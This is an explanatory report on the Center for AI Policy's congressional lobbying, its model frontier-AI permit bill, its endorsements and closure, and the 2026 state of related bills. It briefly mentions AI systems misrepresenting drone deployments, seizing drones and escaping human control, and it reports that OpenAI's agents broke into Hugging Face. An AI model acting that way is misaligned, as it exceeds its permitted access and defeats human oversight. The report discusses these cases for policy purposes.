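On 24 February 2025 CAIP brought AI safety teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building. Green-Lowe said in CAIP's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) that visitors had tested AI tools that "designed new viruses, created audio deepfakes, and misrepresented drone deployments". On its events page, CAIP described exhibits showing how AI could design bioweapons, seize control of armed drones and control humanoid robots. The two drone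 descriptions may refer to different exhibits, but seizing control of an armed drone is much more alarming than misreporting where drones are.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. Green-Lowe named no other member of Congress who came. The former research fellow wrote that CAIP had also invited Senator Richard Blumenthal to speak, and that he probably left slightly more interested in AI safety after trying the demonstrations. CAIP said many staffers attended but gave no number.

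The students were there partly as constituents. Green-Lowe thought one university group could seem idealistic and perhaps naive, but offices would find it harder to dismiss 20 groups working together. By May the network had grown to 25 colleges. CAIP planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington for a day of action that autumn, but closed before then.

### South Dakota

CAIP also lobbied outside Washington. In *South Dakotans Have a Unique Opportunity to Call for Safe AI Legislation*, an article for the state's *Capital Journal*, Green-Lowe (2024) argued that the state had a special place in the national debate on AI. South Dakota's two senators were unusually important to a group like CAIP. Mike Rounds was one of the four senators behind the May 2024 roadmap, and John Thune became Senate majority leader in January 2025.

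Waldrip and a colleague went to South Dakota in late August 2024. They met political representatives, academics and other residents, and helped to host a discussion of AI policy at Dakota State University. The Center for AI Policy wanted binding rules, but its report on the trip, *What South Dakota Thinks About AI*, says South Dakotans were excited about AI in farming, education and health care and strongly wanted to avoid overregulation. "We don't want to get in the way," one representative told the visitors. But people also worried about autonomous weapons, future frontier models, data privacy, scams, and apps that could exploit images of pupils and teachers.

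### The dispute over staff time

Some funders of AI safety work worried that advocacy groups "take up too much oxygen". A staffer with limited time for AI safety might meet CAIP instead of a more persuasive group. The former research fellow accepted there was some trade-off, but thought it was mostly between different causes, or between opposing sides of the same one. He thought a group that made a staffer more interested in AI safety created openings for the others. He cited Senator Blumenthal, who had since attended other AI safety events. But Blumenthal had already put his name to a framework for regulating AI, so he would probably have been willing to attend anyway.

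Green-Lowe's own account of how little time staffers have supports the objection somewhat, since quarterly half-hour meetings with CAIP would take up two hours a year. But CAIP didn't hold enough meetings to see most offices that often. The offices it visited regularly were probably the ones most interested in AI, where staff had more time for the subject and could also meet other groups.

Some people also worried about how well advocates would use the time. Before going to Washington, Wasil consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. Several encouraged him, but one fairly prominent person asked him not to go. He found that people already working there feared that socially inept newcomers would damage existing efforts. He thought this fear was reasonable but that they were too protective. The former research fellow conceded that an office's first meeting about AI safety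 may be especially risky, because a bad first impression is hard to undo. Many of CAIP's meetings must have been first meetings of this kind if, as Green-Lowe said, so many staffers had never heard the argument before.

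## Which bills did it push, and did it find sponsors?

CAIP wrote one large bill and backed about a dozen smaller ones written by others. No member of Congress is known to have agreed to introduce either version of the large bill.

### The model bill

CAIP released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024 and a rewritten version, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. The later version would have required a frontier developer to get a federal permit before releasing a model. Independent auditors would first have had to confirm that the developer had adequate safeguards against a catastrophe (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then have reviewed the audit and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing the permit. The bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training.

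Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe thought these evaluators had little bargaining power because no law required an audit. Companies often gave them a preview version of the model, or too little time. Under the bill's liability section, each company that contributed to a catastrophe could be liable for all of the damage, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by shifting the blame to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and groups of victims could sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

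Emergency powers would have let the government step in immediately if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. These powers drew criticism in the 2024 version. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe accused Neil Chilson, one of the critics, of inflating their duration to six months, when they would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

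Green-Lowe described the 2025 version as friendlier to Republicans because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. Private firms would do more of the testing, but the government would still make the final decision. The bill also kept the permit and the new federal agency, which a member who disliked regulation would probably have objected to most.

### The search for a sponsor

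When the 2024 bill was released, POLITICO reported that it had no congressional sponsors. Green-Lowe said that CAIP had already held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill to discuss it. A year later, Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the new text, but named no sponsor. Green-Lowe's appeal to donors eight days later didn't name one either, although a sponsor would have been about the best news he could have given them. A member of Congress may have privately agreed to be a sponsor, but nothing on record suggests it.

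Green-Lowe's explanation was that Congress was barely willing to discuss even the idea of a binding requirement on American developers. CAIP could still have a plan ready for the next crisis without a sponsor, but a sponsor would have helped a lot, because an introduced bill gets a number and goes to a committee, and other members can cosponsor it.

The unusual launch bothered some people who shared CAIP's concerns. One forum commenter thought promoting a bill with no supporters made AI governance look bad and might push Congress further from the idea, but also called the launch a "high-integrity action".

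Some senators were willing to sponsor bills on catastrophic risk. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. CAIP strongly endorsed it, although it covered the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and not AI systems that act against human wishes. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had published only a one-page framework while CAIP was active, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, three months after CAIP ended most of its work. According to Reason (2025), the bill would require developers to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval. This requirement is close to the core of CAIP's proposal.

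Industry opposition made sponsorship politically difficult. The former research fellow pointed out that a member who took on the AI companies would use up scarce political capital against rich firms with famous executives and broad public approval. Green-Lowe also worried about the companies' power over state governments. He put the budget of the Civil Division of California's Department of Justice at $20 million, which is less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

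CAIP also faced the objection that audits would help China catch up. Green-Lowe replied that much of China's progress came from copying American work, so the bill's security rules for data centres would slow China more than the audits would slow the United States. He also thought it very unlikely that three extra weeks of testing would decide the race. His reply is weaker if audits take months, and CAIP could not know how long they would take because the agency that would oversee them did not exist.

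### Edits and endorsements

CAIP had more success editing other people's bills. Green-Lowe said three offices of fairly senior members had accepted its edits to their drafts. His examples of such edits were strengthening a safety office, protecting the financial independence of its officials, and giving new powers to an agency able to use them. None of the three bills passed. He would not name the offices, and early drafts are usually private, so outsiders have only CAIP's word for the edits.

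Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that three bill sponsors had quoted CAIP's support in their press releases, and that the House Science Committee had linked to its endorsements of several bills. CAIP's *Bill Endorsements* lists seven bills whose sponsors had published its endorsement. Both counts can be right, since one of the seven, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, seems to have come out after Green-Lowe wrote, and the committee's links could account for three more.

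An endorsement shows that a sponsor thought CAIP's name would do no harm and might help. The former research fellow cited research that found bills with more endorsements tend to attract more cosponsors. But a popular bill would attract both endorsements and cosponsors anyway, so the finding doesn't show how much CAIP's support helped.

CAIP's Green-Lowe called the Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 9194, probably the second most important bill of 2024 on biological risks from AI. He feared that terrorists would use AI to design a biological weapon and then order the material by post from a commercial laboratory. The bill would have funded work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how sellers of synthetic DNA should screen orders. Green-Lowe gave its cost as $5 million, but BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, gives $5 million a year for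 five years. The standards would have been voluntary, but CAIP predicted in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) that self-interest and pressure from federal grantmakers would persuade the vast majority of laboratories to comply.

Green-Lowe said CAIP was "literally the only organization listed as an endorser" of this bill. The committee approved it by voice vote on 11 September 2024, along with eight other AI bills. The House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* lists no outside endorsers for any of them. A week after the vote, The App Association (2024), a trade group, wrote to the committee's leaders to applaud the session and included H.R. 9194 in the letter's subject line. CAIP's claim may still be literally true, since the letter praised a package of nine bills after the vote rather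 than endorsing this one beforehand, but it would be wrong to infer that no one else supported the bill.

CAIP tried to get these bills to a final vote before the 118th Congress ended. It organised a letter from twelve groups asking the leaders of both chambers to pass bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved, according to CAIP's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*. H.R. 9194 never got past committee.

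### Defence bills, whistleblowers and Tom Kean

Green-Lowe said several offices had invited CAIP's fifteen proposals for the 2026 NDAA and spending bills, but he did not publish the texts or name the offices. The former research fellow repeated the number that September but reported no result. CAIP had lost most of its staff well before the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, and before it could see the proposals through. There is no public evidence that any of them became law.

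The group also published a short list of more achievable requests each year. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it asked for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. The 2025 plan kept the requests on cybersecurity and whistleblowers and added one on planning by frontier developers, and CAIP drafted a model bill on each subject.

Of CAIP's proposals, whistleblower protection went furthest. In his May 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe said he expected a bill within weeks and planned to lobby other offices to help it advance. He presumably meant Grassley's bill, but CAIP had almost no time left to work on it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a broader bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, later included whistleblower protections.

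CAIP was free to support candidates but did so only once, in what it called a small pilot project. On 30 October 2024 it endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah, after both answered its questionnaire (Center for AI Policy, 2024). Kean wrote that Congress should help set minimum cybersecurity protections for companies, perhaps including mandatory encryption standards and regular audits, to guard against Chinese theft.

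Six weeks later Kean wrote to the chief executives of major AI companies, asking for details of how they were preventing breaches and keeping their voluntary commitments to the White House (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats*, 2024). He mentioned a hacker who had got into OpenAI's systems and a Google employee accused of leaking secrets to Chinese companies.

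Green-Lowe said one letter had echoed language from CAIP's questionnaire. Kean's office did not mention CAIP in its announcement. Kean's questionnaire answer shows that he was already worried about Chinese theft, and he had worked on AI bills before the endorsement. CAIP may have supplied some of the wording, but the evidence that it prompted the letters is weak.

### Could such lobbying do harm?

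Some people in AI safety feared that groups like CAIP would make the issue partisan. The former research fellow took this seriously, and suggested that climate change may have become partisan because climate advocates failed to build ties with both parties. He replied that CAIP had ties with both parties, and that AI would enter party politics whether or not safety advocates took part.

A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a later post in the series that began with Green-Lowe's appeal, recommends that advocates insist on cosponsors from both parties for every bill they endorse. The commenter blames earlier advocates for pushing Biden's executive order, which only one party supported. CAIP mostly did what the commenter recommends. At least six of the seven bills on its endorsement page had support from both parties, and its two chosen candidates came from different parties, but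 the model bill had no named supporter from either party.

Another worry was that a badly designed law would be hard to remove. The former research fellow said that Congress repeals, on average, fewer than one law outright per two-year term. He thought critics should say which parts of CAIP's proposals would cause trouble, and he suggested an expiry date or compulsory renewal. Green-Lowe replied that the model bill already let the executive branch update technical details as AI changed.

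Updating a threshold would not help much if the permit system turned out to be a mistake. An expiry date would help more, but it would also give companies a fixed deadline for lobbying against the law's renewal. CAIP had chosen Congress because its decisions last, so it could not remove this risk without giving up some of that permanence.

### Why the money ran out

In 2024 Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit each new employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He said the funders who turned him down had no specific criticism they could share. Some had better opportunities, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

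Several people told the former research fellow that CAIP's biggest mistake was hiring too fast, which left employees in jobs that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only part of the problem. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early, including the one who doubted that Congress would act soon. That doubt must have troubled donors as well, since CAIP said its work might not produce results until after a crisis.

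He also blamed funders for setting too high a bar. He thought they expected an advocacy group to have superb leaders and staff with long experience of AI safety or Capitol Hill, partly because they feared the harms described above. He estimated, very roughly, that direct advocacy received $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year. Tax status also made it harder to get funding. Green-Lowe wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier backer, had recently announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

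CAIP's own mistakes probably mattered more than a general dislike of advocacy. Other advocacy groups started in the same period without obvious money trouble, and the former research fellow, who held the opposite view when he began writing, moved towards this one after talking to people who knew the funders. But the two explanations overlap, since a group with hiring problems could have survived under more forgiving funders. Neither the former fellow nor Green-Lowe reported that any funder had objected to the model bill's lack of a sponsor.

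### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Several of the modest bills made progress after CAIP closed. The House passed a new version of the DNA screening bill on 20 July 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *An Act To amend the Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* (2026). By then, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had gone further and signed a letter for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had also introduced a bill to require screening.

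The House Science Committee also approved new versions of three other bills that CAIP had welcomed in 2024, on computing resources for researchers, AI education in schools and training in trustworthy AI. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists them alongside a bill for an AI security centre at NIST. That bill would forbid the centre to regulate anyone. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

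Binding rules for frontier developers also found sponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill includes independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire licensed private verifiers. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the responsible secretary, who could consider an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the bill to also cover containment, according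 to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

By early December there were three serious proposals, including Trahan's revision of that bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. CAIP's bill would also have let the government block such models, but through a separate agency.

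| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP's Responsible AI Act (2025) | None known | Private auditors | Permit required |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verifiers | Approval required |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |

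Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest to CAIP's approach to testing and release. The SAFE AI Act goes further than CAIP did in one respect, by letting the government limit how fast a company's models improve. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months. Any of the three bills not enacted before the new Congress opens in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

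The executive branch had already begun to act without a new law. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The group complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Developers therefore face both outside audits and a government veto, but a later president could drop either, which is why Green-Lowe went to Congress.

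None of these accounts credits CAIP with the change. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* traces the idea of licensed private verifiers to legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who proposed it in April 2023, two months before CAIP launched.
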